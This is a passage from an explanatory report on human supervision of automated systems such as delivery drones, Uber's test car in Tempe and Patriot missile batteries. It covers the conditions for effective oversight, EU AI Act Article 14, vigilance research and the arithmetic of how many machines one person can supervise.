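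Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well, which does not require perfect knowledge. The supervisor must be able to see that the drone is heading for glass, and must know which command will help and how the drone will respond to it.

Self-control means being able to choose any of the available actions and carry it out. A supervisor lacks it when having a seizure, after going without sleep, or when the work is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would inevitably wander.

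A supervisor has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other interests. A supervisor who earns a bonus for every completed delivery may see that a greenhouse is at risk and still let the drone continue, hoping nothing goes wrong.

Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible when they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. They summarize effective supervision as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The argument for supervision depends on the supervisor being able to foresee and influence what the machine does, and these conditions describe much of what that requires.

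A supervisor who arrives drunk lacks self-control during the shift, so under the equation they are not responsible for what happens then. Most people would still blame them. Tracing explains why by basing their responsibility on the earlier choice to drink before work, so the equation has to be supplemented with tracing in cases like this.

Each condition comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much is enough. They also point out that the same measure can both help and hinder supervision. Making supervisors explain their decisions may keep them alert, but a supervisor who has to file a report after every override may let a dubious landing go ahead if they doubt the report will sound convincing. The design of the job also matters. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), based on design workshops, links the four conditions to work that is stimulating,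 allows some autonomy and feels worthwhile. It also notes that designers may be unable to stop a person with bad intentions.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns similar ideas into law. Providers, the companies that develop AI systems, must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

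- understand its capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

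Most of this fits the four conditions, but Sterz and colleagues, who examined the text shortly before its adoption, found it uneven. An inspector can check for a stop button much more easily than for an adequate understanding of a system's limits. The article covers a system's output but not its input, although a drone supervisor may need to know that a camera is dirty. It mentions automation bias but not exhaustion or low motivation, and it contains almost nothing about intentions. Courts will eventually have to decide what "effective" means, and Sterz and colleagues offer their definition partly to help with that.

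These duties do not apply yet. An amendment to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that it moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including AI used in employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI built into many products already covered by EU safety law.

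Even then, Article 14 will not govern most drones directly. The Act puts civil aviation law, including the rules on unmanned aircraft, in a separate part of its list of product laws. For products in that part, lawmakers must take the Act's human oversight requirements into account when they write new aviation rules, but they do not bind manufacturers by themselves. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

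Software that works alongside a drone may still fall under Article 14. The Act's stand-alone high-risk uses include AI that sets priorities for dispatching emergency services. A program that decides which of two patients gets the only defibrillator drone would probably qualify, while the program that lands the drone would not. For the supervisor of an ordinary delivery flight, Article 14 is a useful model of good practice but does not provide legal protection.

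### A checklist, and one missing item

The philosophical conditions and the legal list both reduce to five things that a company can check before it puts a supervisor in charge.

| Item | Question for the company | Condition it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Can the supervisor see where the drone is, what is around it and what the software will do next? | Epistemic access |
| Time | Is there enough time between the first sign of danger and the harm for a person to notice, understand and act? | Epistemic access and causal power |
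| Authority | May the supervisor stop a flight without permission, and without a penalty if the danger turns out to be false? | Causal power and fitting intentions |
| Means | Does the stop command work over the radio link, and does it leave the drone somewhere safe? | Causal power |
| Competence | Has the supervisor practiced with the failures this type of drone really has? | Epistemic access |

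Self-control is not on the list because it depends on the person and varies from hour to hour, though a company influences it through shift lengths and job design. The five items do not compensate for one another, so even an excellent display is useless to a supervisor who has no time to read it.

In this invented example, the supervisor lacks only the time to intervene. A defibrillator drone is descending toward a driveway at 3 meters per second. When it is 12 meters up, a child runs underneath, and the software sounds an alarm. The drone will reach the ground in 4 seconds. The supervisor has been watching another drone and needs 2 seconds to find the right display, 3 seconds to understand the picture and 1 second to press "stop". The radio link adds half a second, so the command takes effect 6.5 seconds after the alarm, which is 2.5 seconds too late.

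The supervisor had a clear picture, full authority, a working button and good training, but even a careful person in the same seat would have failed to respond to the alarm in time. Responsibility lies mainly with whoever chose the speed of descent and the height at which the alarm sounds. A hasty investigator might still blame human error, because the flight log will show an alarm followed by no timely response.

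An easy fix is to slow the descent to 1 meter per second, so that it takes 12 seconds and leaves 5.5 seconds to spare. Better still, the drone could stop and hover when the alarm sounds until the supervisor approves the rest of the descent. A slow supervisor would then delay the defibrillator, which matters to the patient, but would no longer endanger the child.

### The moral crumple zone

The supervisor in that example is close to what Elish (2019) described. *Moral Crumple Zones* examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems, along with their press coverage, and describes how responsibility can fall on a person who had limited control over the system's actions. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone, as EPIC, an organization for ethnographers who work in business, summarizes it, protects the technological system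 at the expense of the nearest human. This may be accidental or intentional.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the plant had sent the command to close it. The staff took the light to mean that the valve was shut. By the checklist, they lacked information, but for a long time much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes.

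The concept describes cases in which someone's share of the blame exceeds their share of the control. The person at the controls may still be partly at fault. Whether a case fits depends on what that person could have done. Few accidents have left as detailed a record of this as the one in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo sport utility vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Experimental driving software fitted by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had been controlling the car for about 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the software, and to take over in an emergency.

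The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal fault, reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data and cameras. The sequence below is from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
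| About 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down toward the center console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", never placing her in the car's path | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
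| 1.2 | Predicts a collision it can no longer steer around, and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software had more than five seconds of data about Herzberg, but it discarded the record of where she had been each time it changed her classification, so it could not work out that she was crossing. Its designers had also not planned for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

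Uber's engineers built in the one-second suppression because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software could check the danger or the person could take over, but the car gave no signal when the pause began. If the hardest braking the engineers allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

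The car's original automatic braking system, fitted by Volvo, might have saved Herzberg, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming its sensors worked ideally. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

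### What Vasquez could have done

The NTSB concluded that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react in time to prevent the crash. Street lamps lit the road and nothing blocked the view. Vasquez had driven the route in self-driving mode 73 times and completed a three-week training course that included exercises with jaywalkers.

Vasquez had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and earlier on the same stretch of road she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. Records from a streaming service showed that a television show was playing on her account throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no such activity. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports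 that her lawyers later said instead that the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging app on a company phone on her knee.

By the checklist, Vasquez had what she needed. She could see the road, had the authority to take over, had a working brake and steering wheel, and knew how to use them. She also had enough time, but only if she was already watching. Anyone who relied on the car's alarm would have had a fifth of a second. She lacked sustained attention, so a company that checks the five items must also consider self-control. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. The next section explains why attention lapses in this kind of work.

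### What the company had done

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause of the crash. It listed as contributing causes the inadequate risk assessment at Uber's group, its ineffective oversight of the people in its cars, and its lack of measures against their complacency. It attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight of testing by Arizona's transportation department.

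Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to one person, which let it run more cars but left it dependent on that person's attention. A camera filmed the person, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. Uber knew that some people used phones on duty, because it had caught 18 doing so in the eleven months to February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Its self-driving group had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager.

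After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that alerts both the driver and a manager when the driver looks away for several seconds. It kept Volvo's automatic braking on and removed the one-second suppression. Uber made these changes within nine months, which suggests they were feasible before Herzberg died.

### Who was prosecuted

Tempe is in Maricopa County, but prosecutors in neighboring Yavapai County took over the question of Uber's liability because of a possible conflict of interest. In March 2019 they found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, the radio station WAMC (2019) reported. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019).

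Only Vasquez was convicted of a crime. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber should share the blame for leaving her alone in the car, and that such a crash was only a matter of time. NHPR reports that the felony could become a misdemeanor if she completed her probation.

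The label "moral crumple zone" fits Vasquez only in part. She could have prevented the death by doing what the company had trained her to do, so some blame is fair. But she had no say over the discarded tracking data, the suppressed brakes, the disabled Volvo system or the empty passenger seat. Other people made those decisions, and none of them was held criminally responsible. The Tempe case therefore illustrates Elish's idea best in how the court system distributed consequences, since Vasquez was not a powerless supervisor.

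The case also resembles the gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn about, in which engineers understand a machine's limits but leave the consequences to its users, who trust it too much. Uber's engineers relied on an alert operator to make up for the software's weaknesses, but the operator behaved as if the software could drive safely on its own. A company that knew both facts should not have sent the car out, and Uber could have learned about the operator's behavior from recordings it had.

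### Do oversight rules protect bad systems?

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined policies on software that helps officials make decisions. According to Sterz and colleagues, he covered 41 documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, and others require human discretion.

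Green has two objections to policies that require human oversight. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors and biases, so the policies do not provide the protection they are meant to. Second, if everyone believes that a human will catch mistakes, an agency can adopt a flawed system with a false sense of security, and the vendors and policymakers behind it face less accountability for the harm. Oversight then helps to legitimize a system that should not be in use. Green would instead require evidence that people can oversee a particular system before an institution relies on them to do so.

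Sterz and colleagues give the best reply, accepting that the evidence is mixed but denying that it discredits oversight in general, because people do sometimes catch a machine's errors. They cite a study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues of staff who screened calls to a child welfare hotline with the help of a computer's risk score. When a fault produced wrong scores, the staff were less likely to follow them, even though overriding the computer required a manager's approval. Other research suggests that practice with a system's errors helps people spot them later. Sterz and colleagues conclude that critics and supporters need to define effective oversight before they can judge whether oversight works.

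This reply answers Green's first objection better than his second. The hotline staff had heard the callers, so they had information beyond the score, and their success supports the view that oversight can work when its conditions hold. But a company can claim to meet those conditions whether or not it does. Uber could have said in 2018 that its drivers had training, a clear view and a working brake, and a regulator would have needed the recordings to learn how the drivers behaved. Green's demand for evidence in advance is therefore compatible with the four conditions, and the two work better together.

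His evidence also comes mainly from software that advises on decisions about people, such as who gets bail or benefits. Errors in these decisions can stay hidden for years. A drone descending toward a greenhouse is visibly making a mistake, so a supervisor who is watching has a better chance of noticing it. The worry about misplaced accountability applies more directly to drones, since it depends on how institutions behave after an accident, whatever kind of machine failed.

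### How supervisors judge their own responsibility

Supervisors may disagree with courts about who is to blame. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested supervisors' views with 274 people who oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten short videos of flights in which something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera. For each flight, they had up to seven seconds to choose one of the responses offered or reject them all.

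The screen always listed six responses, but an AI system blocked some as unsafe. Depending on the group, participants could select six, four, two or one. In the first nine flights, the AI always left the correct response available. In the tenth, every response led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one.

People with a single available response felt less responsible than those in the other groups. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about the situation, which matches the philosophical conditions for responsibility, causal power and knowledge. People with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Accuracy improved only in the group with one option, where almost the only possible mistake was to reject it.

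Designers face an awkward choice, because the only restriction that made the flights safer in this experiment also made supervisors feel less responsible and left them little to contribute. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require a human supervisor at all in such an arrangement. Their participants were not trained supervisors and nobody could get hurt, so professionals might respond differently.

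Participants also rated how responsible the AI and its developer were. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly between the groups, and ratings of the AI differed only between people with one option and people with six. People who felt less responsible did not shift the blame to the developer. Participants generally held the AI and the developer equally responsible, although most philosophers deny that a computer can be a moral agent. Faas and colleagues did not ask about the company that employs the supervisor, or how outsiders would divide the blame, so the results cannot be used to predict what a jury would do.

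The last flight raises doubts about Faas and colleagues' conclusion that people felt responsible when they had a meaningful choice. No choice could have saved the drone on that flight, yet when participants answered the questions just afterward, those with two or more options still felt more responsible than those with one. They may have been thinking of earlier flights, or they may not have realized that every option was useless. If the second explanation is right, a company could give a supervisor several buttons that do not help, and the supervisor might sincerely accept blame that belongs to the people who designed the controls.

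## What monitoring an automated system demands of a person

Rafaela Vasquez, who was behind the wheel in Tempe, looked away from the road, but more conscientious people also do this job badly. Someone who supervises a reliable machine has to stay ready for hours for an event that rarely happens. When it does, they have to notice it, work out what is happening and take over, sometimes within seconds. People fail at each of these tasks for different reasons, so a measure that helps with one may not help with another.

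### Fading attention

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, yet they missed more and more signals as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

Mackworth's volunteers watched a clock hand that moved in regular steps and pressed a button whenever it took a double step. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* reports about 12 double steps per half-hour, in a session that usually lasted two hours. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first 30 minutes and then declined more gradually, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a book chapter on the research that followed. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

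Many later experiments have confirmed this decline. It is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. But in one set of experiments, people watched between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. In another experiment, people who watched three displays got worse from the first signal. A drone supervisor with several aircraft on screen could resemble either group.

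Psychologists also disagree about what fades. A supervisor may become worse at telling a fault from normal behavior, may become reluctant to report a fault without being sure, or may simply stop looking. Signal detection theory separates the first possibility from the second by comparing the hit rate *H*, the share of real signals a person reports, with the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of harmless events they report by mistake. The person's sensitivity, written *d′*, is

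*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

Suppose that early in a shift a supervisor reports 84 percent of faults and wrongly flags 16 percent of normal readings. Then *d′* is 1 − (−1), or 2. An hour later the supervisor reports 50 percent of faults and wrongly flags about 2 percent of normal readings, so *d′* is 0 − (−2), which is still 2. The supervisor now misses half the faults but can tell faults from normal readings as well as before. The only change is that they want to be surer before reporting a fault, so their employer might do more good by no longer criticizing false alarms than by offering a rest.

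People detect fewer signals the longer they keep watch, and although this decline is well established, its cause is still unsettled. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that most experiments up to the 1970s attributed the missed signals mainly to growing caution about reporting them. A 1995 analysis of 42 studies then found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of the 138 conditions it covered. The review treats that conclusion as open to challenge, partly because people who look away for part of a watch report fewer signals and fewer false alarms, which can make them look both more cautious and less sensitive than they are.

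Researchers also disagree about whether laboratory experiments exaggerate the problem. Wohleber et al. (2019) describe the two positions in *Vigilance and Automation*. Peter Hancock blames the dull displays of typical experiments, which bore people, take away their sense of control, and need not be copied in real workplaces. Joel Warm and his colleagues think automation makes a decline in vigilance more likely however good the display is, because people watch a process instead of controlling it.

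The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when the signal stays in place until someone notices it. Designers can apply this by keeping a low-battery warning on the screen, but some hazards, such as a child running under a descending drone, may be visible for only a moment.

### Rare events

People also miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare, even at the start of a watch. In a 1969 experiment by Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun, a row of six disks appeared every two seconds, and volunteers had to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2 to 36 percent. Volunteers who saw more of these rows detected a higher proportion of them and raised more false alarms. Other experiments have found the same effect on accuracy and shown that people respond faster when signals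 are frequent.

Drone supervisors deal with much rarer events than Mackworth's volunteers, who had a signal every two or three minutes. Suppose that one delivery in 2,000 needs a person to intervene and that a supervisor watches 100 deliveries per shift. The supervisor will need to intervene about once every 20 shifts. If engineers make the drones twice as reliable, that becomes once every 40 shifts. The drones are then safer overall, but the supervisor has even less reason to expect trouble on any given shift.

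Even an accurate alarm is of limited help when emergencies are rare, because most of its warnings may be false. An alarm might catch 99 percent of emergencies and go off by mistake in only 1 percent of normal deliveries. If one delivery in 2,000 is an emergency, the alarm will still sound about 20 times by mistake for each real emergency. A supervisor who dismisses every alarm will be right about 20 times out of 21, so supervisors learn to ignore the alarm. Designers can make it less sensitive, but it will then miss more emergencies or sound later. Uber's engineers faced the same choice when they suppressed braking to avoid false alarms.

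### Getting back into the loop

A supervisor has to do more than notice an alarm. The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the facts, understanding what they mean together, and anticipating what will happen next. A supervisor can fail at any of them. For example, a supervisor may need to see that a drone has 30 percent of its battery left and is flying into the wind, understand that it therefore can't get home, and anticipate that it will come down over a river in four minutes unless it turns toward an emergency landing site now.

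Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects this awareness in a 1995 route-planning experiment. Volunteers chose routes with varying amounts of help from a computer, which then failed. Those who had left more of the work to the computer understood the situation less well and took longer to decide after it failed. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from working through a problem to watching the computer produce an answer.

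Experience outside the laboratory supports these findings. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as a psychologist working with the US Army's Patriot missile system, and reports considerable evidence that people who have been out of the loop are slower to detect an abnormal situation and act on it. In the invented driveway accident described earlier, the supervisor needed 3 seconds to understand the picture. This research suggests that 3 seconds is optimistic for someone whose mind was elsewhere.

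### Too much trust

An alert supervisor can still fail to check what a machine is doing. Complacency means monitoring a machine less than one should because it usually works. Automation bias, which the EU AI Act requires providers to guard against, also includes following a machine's advice when other information contradicts it.

The best-known experiment on complacency, by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh in 1993, used a simplified flight simulator. Volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. Volunteers whose computer had constant reliability caught about 33 percent of the faults it missed, while those whose computer varied in reliability caught about 82 percent. When volunteers only had to watch the engines, they noticed most of the faults the computer missed. Complacency therefore looks more like a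 decision about where to spend limited attention than like laziness, and that decision is reasonable as long as the machine works.

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on complacency and automation bias in 2010. They concluded that both affect experts as well as beginners, that simple practice does not remove complacency, and that instructions to be careful do not prevent automation bias. A company that relies mainly on warnings in its training manual may therefore have little protection against automation bias.

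Trust also affects how much work people want to hand over to automation. In *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues showed ten people with drone experience videos of simulated drone deliveries and asked who should do each part of the work. Those who trusted the automation more wanted it to do more of the flying, delivering and returning. The study was small and used recordings, so it can only suggest how supervisors would behave on duty.

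### Skills that fade when machines do the work

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people the parts that are too hard to automate. These people have to take over when conditions are at their worst, but routine work no longer gives them the practice they need. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues recall in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* that human factors specialists have concluded that the person matters more as the automation advances.

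Later evidence partly supports Bainbridge's argument, which was not based on an experiment. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away some of the automatic systems. The pilots, even those who said they rarely practiced, could still handle the aircraft well. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that computers normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing that an instrument had failed.

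This pattern matters for drone supervisors who, like Wing's, have no joystick. They can still lose the ability to tell where each aircraft is, what is wrong with it and which command will help.

### Four hours with little to do

Most discussion of one person supervising many drones is about overload, which does happen as fleets grow. Having too little to do gets less attention, though it's a familiar part of the job. Mkrtchyan and colleagues quote a Predator pilot who described "12 hours sitting on a house trying to stay awake". They also mention the crew of Northwest Airlines flight 188, who flew 150 miles past Minneapolis in 2009, and they think automation contributed to the lapse.

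*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which 30 people each supervised four simulated vehicles for four hours. The vehicles searched an area by themselves, and the supervisor identified any targets they found and approved attacks on hostile ones. The software prompted participants for a decision every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group. They sat three to a room with phones, books and snacks, while cameras recorded where they looked.

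Participants in the simulation spent almost half the time distracted, meaning they were not attending to it at all. Their ability to stay focused declined over the four hours, though they generally got faster at answering the system's prompts. MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* adds that the work required their input only about 5 percent of the time, but most people kept themselves busy with it for 11 percent, which suggests they wanted more to do.

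The best performer was also the most attentive. But the second-best scored only 1 percent lower despite being distracted for almost a third of the session, and four of the top five were distracted for more than a third. The second-best performer compensated by checking his screen often. During a political argument with another participant that lasted about two hours, he turned to it roughly 42 times an hour.

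Cummings and colleagues concluded that people can manage boredom by switching their attention efficiently. That is fair for their simulation, where a target stayed available long after it first appeared. But 42 glances an hour, or one every 86 seconds, would be too few for a supervisor with 4 seconds to save a child under a drone. The study better supports designing work that tolerates a distracted supervisor than trusting supervisors to manage their own distractions.

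The study also suggests that boredom does not always make people perform worse. The bored group had both the highest and the lowest scores when compared with people who had done a busier version of the same task. An employer who plans for the average supervisor will be unprepared for the one who falls asleep, as one participant did for nearly half an hour.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

All of these weaknesses were present in Iraq in 2003, when American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. By Hawley's count, these were two of the system's 11 engagements during the invasion. A Patriot battery uses radar to track aircraft and missiles and fires its own missiles at those it classifies as hostile. In semi-automatic mode, the crew must approve each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the crew stops it, although they can still abort the missile in flight.

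The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the British inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. Because of a fault its crew didn't know about, the Tornado did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen.

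If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practiced recognizing threats in general but had learned little about recognizing false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a partial picture of the airspace and no direct link to headquarters, which they could otherwise have consulted in the minute they had.

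Commanders then tried to give crews a chance to double-check the system before it fired. They left it in automatic mode but ordered the batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, two batteries mistook a Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. Hawley says electromagnetic interference had created a false missile track. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, told the batteries to make their launchers ready.

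The director meant only to ready the launchers, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once. The director either did not know that a battery was in this mode or had forgotten. The Patriot missile flew toward a target that did not exist, detected the F/A-18 nearby and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. After the launch, the only remaining protection was for someone to realize what had happened while the missile was in the air. Even in semi-automatic mode, crews had "just a few seconds" to decide, according to a news report reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan Dennis White*.

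American investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody was charged or disciplined, as American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported. After the second shooting, however, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile. Hawley thinks this was unjust, because the board used knowledge it gained later to judge what the director did in a few seconds. In his view, both crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

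People who looked into the shootings also disagreed about the cause. Major General Michael Vane, then the chief of air defense artillery, worried about "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation" among the crews, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened the officers' ability to keep track of other aircraft. Hawley blames the Army itself, which cut training and put less experienced people in the crews after the 1991 Gulf War, even though he had warned in a 1992 paper about relying on automatic mode.

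Hawley is judging an organization that ignored his advice, so his account warrants some caution. But the British inquiry, which had no stake in that dispute, also named training and firing doctrine as contributing factors. Vane is also right that the crews trusted the system too much, and the Army had taught them to do so.

### What supervisors need from their employers

There is little evidence that employers can solve this problem by hiring people who don't get bored. MIT News reports that conscientiousness was common among the top performers in the four-hour study, although Cummings suspected that conscientious people might hesitate when they had to fire a weapon. Mkrtchyan and colleagues gave nine students personality and boredom questionnaires before a similar test, but the results predicted little about performance. The best and worst performers were equally prone to boredom. Nine people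 are too few to rule out a useful screening questionnaire, but these results don't justify a hiring policy.

Training with deliberate failures has better support. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes several experiments in which people who practiced on frequent signals did better later, even when the later signals were rare. These experiments used simple signals, and some of the benefit may come from a greater willingness to report anything odd, which might not be a bad thing in a drone supervisor. A company could also add simulated failures to ordinary shifts so that supervisors see failures more often, as long as nobody mistakes a real emergency for a drill.

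The failures used in training have to vary. Hawley criticizes the "rote drills" that Patriot crews practiced before 2003, which taught them procedures but little judgment. The Army has since added incidents like the two shootings to its training, and *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop program that gives inexperienced crew members complex cases to solve. Yet Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

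Practice at taking over helps people monitor as well as act. Zhang and colleagues describe another experiment by Parasuraman's group, in which some volunteers watched the engines themselves for 10 minutes in the middle of a session before handing the job back to the computer. Afterward they caught significantly more of its errors than people who had left it in charge throughout. This is among the easiest measures to adopt, but the experiment lasted only hours, and the benefit may not last over a career. Simulators can also supply practice, but Hawley notes that they are weakest at recreating the extreme situations in which a person is most needed.

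The research supports frequent breaks more clearly than any particular limit on shift length. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a 1958 experiment described in *The vigilance decrement*, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both missed signals and slow reactions. Predator crews have worked shifts of up to 12 hours, even though the decline sets in within half an hour. But when people rotate more often, whoever takes over must rebuild a picture of every flight, and Porat and colleagues warn that crews can lose their orientation and situation awareness in such switches.

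Interrupting people at set times is less promising. Mkrtchyan and colleagues had their nine students work one four-hour session with chimes that prompted them to look at the screen and one without. The chimes did not significantly change scores, and they confused some participants who were already paying attention. The most distracted participant may have benefited. The students were distracted only 12 percent of the time, so the test provides little evidence about people who are distracted more often.

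Better displays can greatly improve the first level of situation awareness. Porat and colleagues asked five experienced military crew members to monitor the health of five simulated drones by comparing numbers on a screen with a paper checklist. Checking one drone took 5 minutes, and finding the source of a fault took 13 on average. The researchers then showed all five drones at once and marked each reading as normal, a warning or a fault. A check now took 2 minutes, and the crew members noticed most faults early, in about 5 seconds. They were no faster at finding the source of a fault or noticing that a drone had left its route.

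The same five people took part each time, so practice may explain some of the gain, but the gain was large. The colored warnings helped people notice that something was wrong but did not help them understand it. Sound can also help people notice problems, since people generally detect more signals when they can both see and hear them.

A display should also show the machine's next planned action and its confidence level. The 2003 shootings strongly support this. A message that a ready launcher would fire immediately might have stopped the tactical director, and a sign that the Tornado only loosely matched a missile's profile might have persuaded the crew to wait. But this inference rests on two accidents, and a display of uncertainty could also slow people down or give them one more number to ignore. A company should test such a display with its own supervisors before relying on it.

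Finally, the supervisor needs authority to stop the machine, and an employer who will accept some unnecessary stops. Hawley has watched the American military satisfy its rule of "positive human control" with little more than a person sitting at the console. He also describes human control that was too restrictive. After the second shooting, the Air Force allowed Patriot batteries to fire only with its specific permission, which often takes longer to get than a ballistic missile takes to arrive. When many missiles arrive at once, people who insist on checking each one may let some through.

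A delivery company rarely faces that dilemma, because its drones can usually hover while someone decides. If they hover whenever the software's confidence is low, the supervisor's alertness matters mostly for failures the software does not detect.

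## How to calculate how many machines one person can supervise

A drone that hovers because its software is unsure needs its supervisor's help before the battery runs low, and other drones may be hovering at the same time. The number of drones one person can supervise therefore depends on how often the drones need help and how long it takes to help them. Robotics researchers built a formula from these two quantities in the early 2000s. Others have since corrected it for delays, and one group has proposed a different formula for aircraft that rarely need help.

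### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time, or NT, is the average time a machine performs acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time, or IT, is the average time a person then has to spend with the machine to get it working properly again. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used them to work out what share of a person's attention one robot takes up:

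attention demand = IT / (NT + IT).

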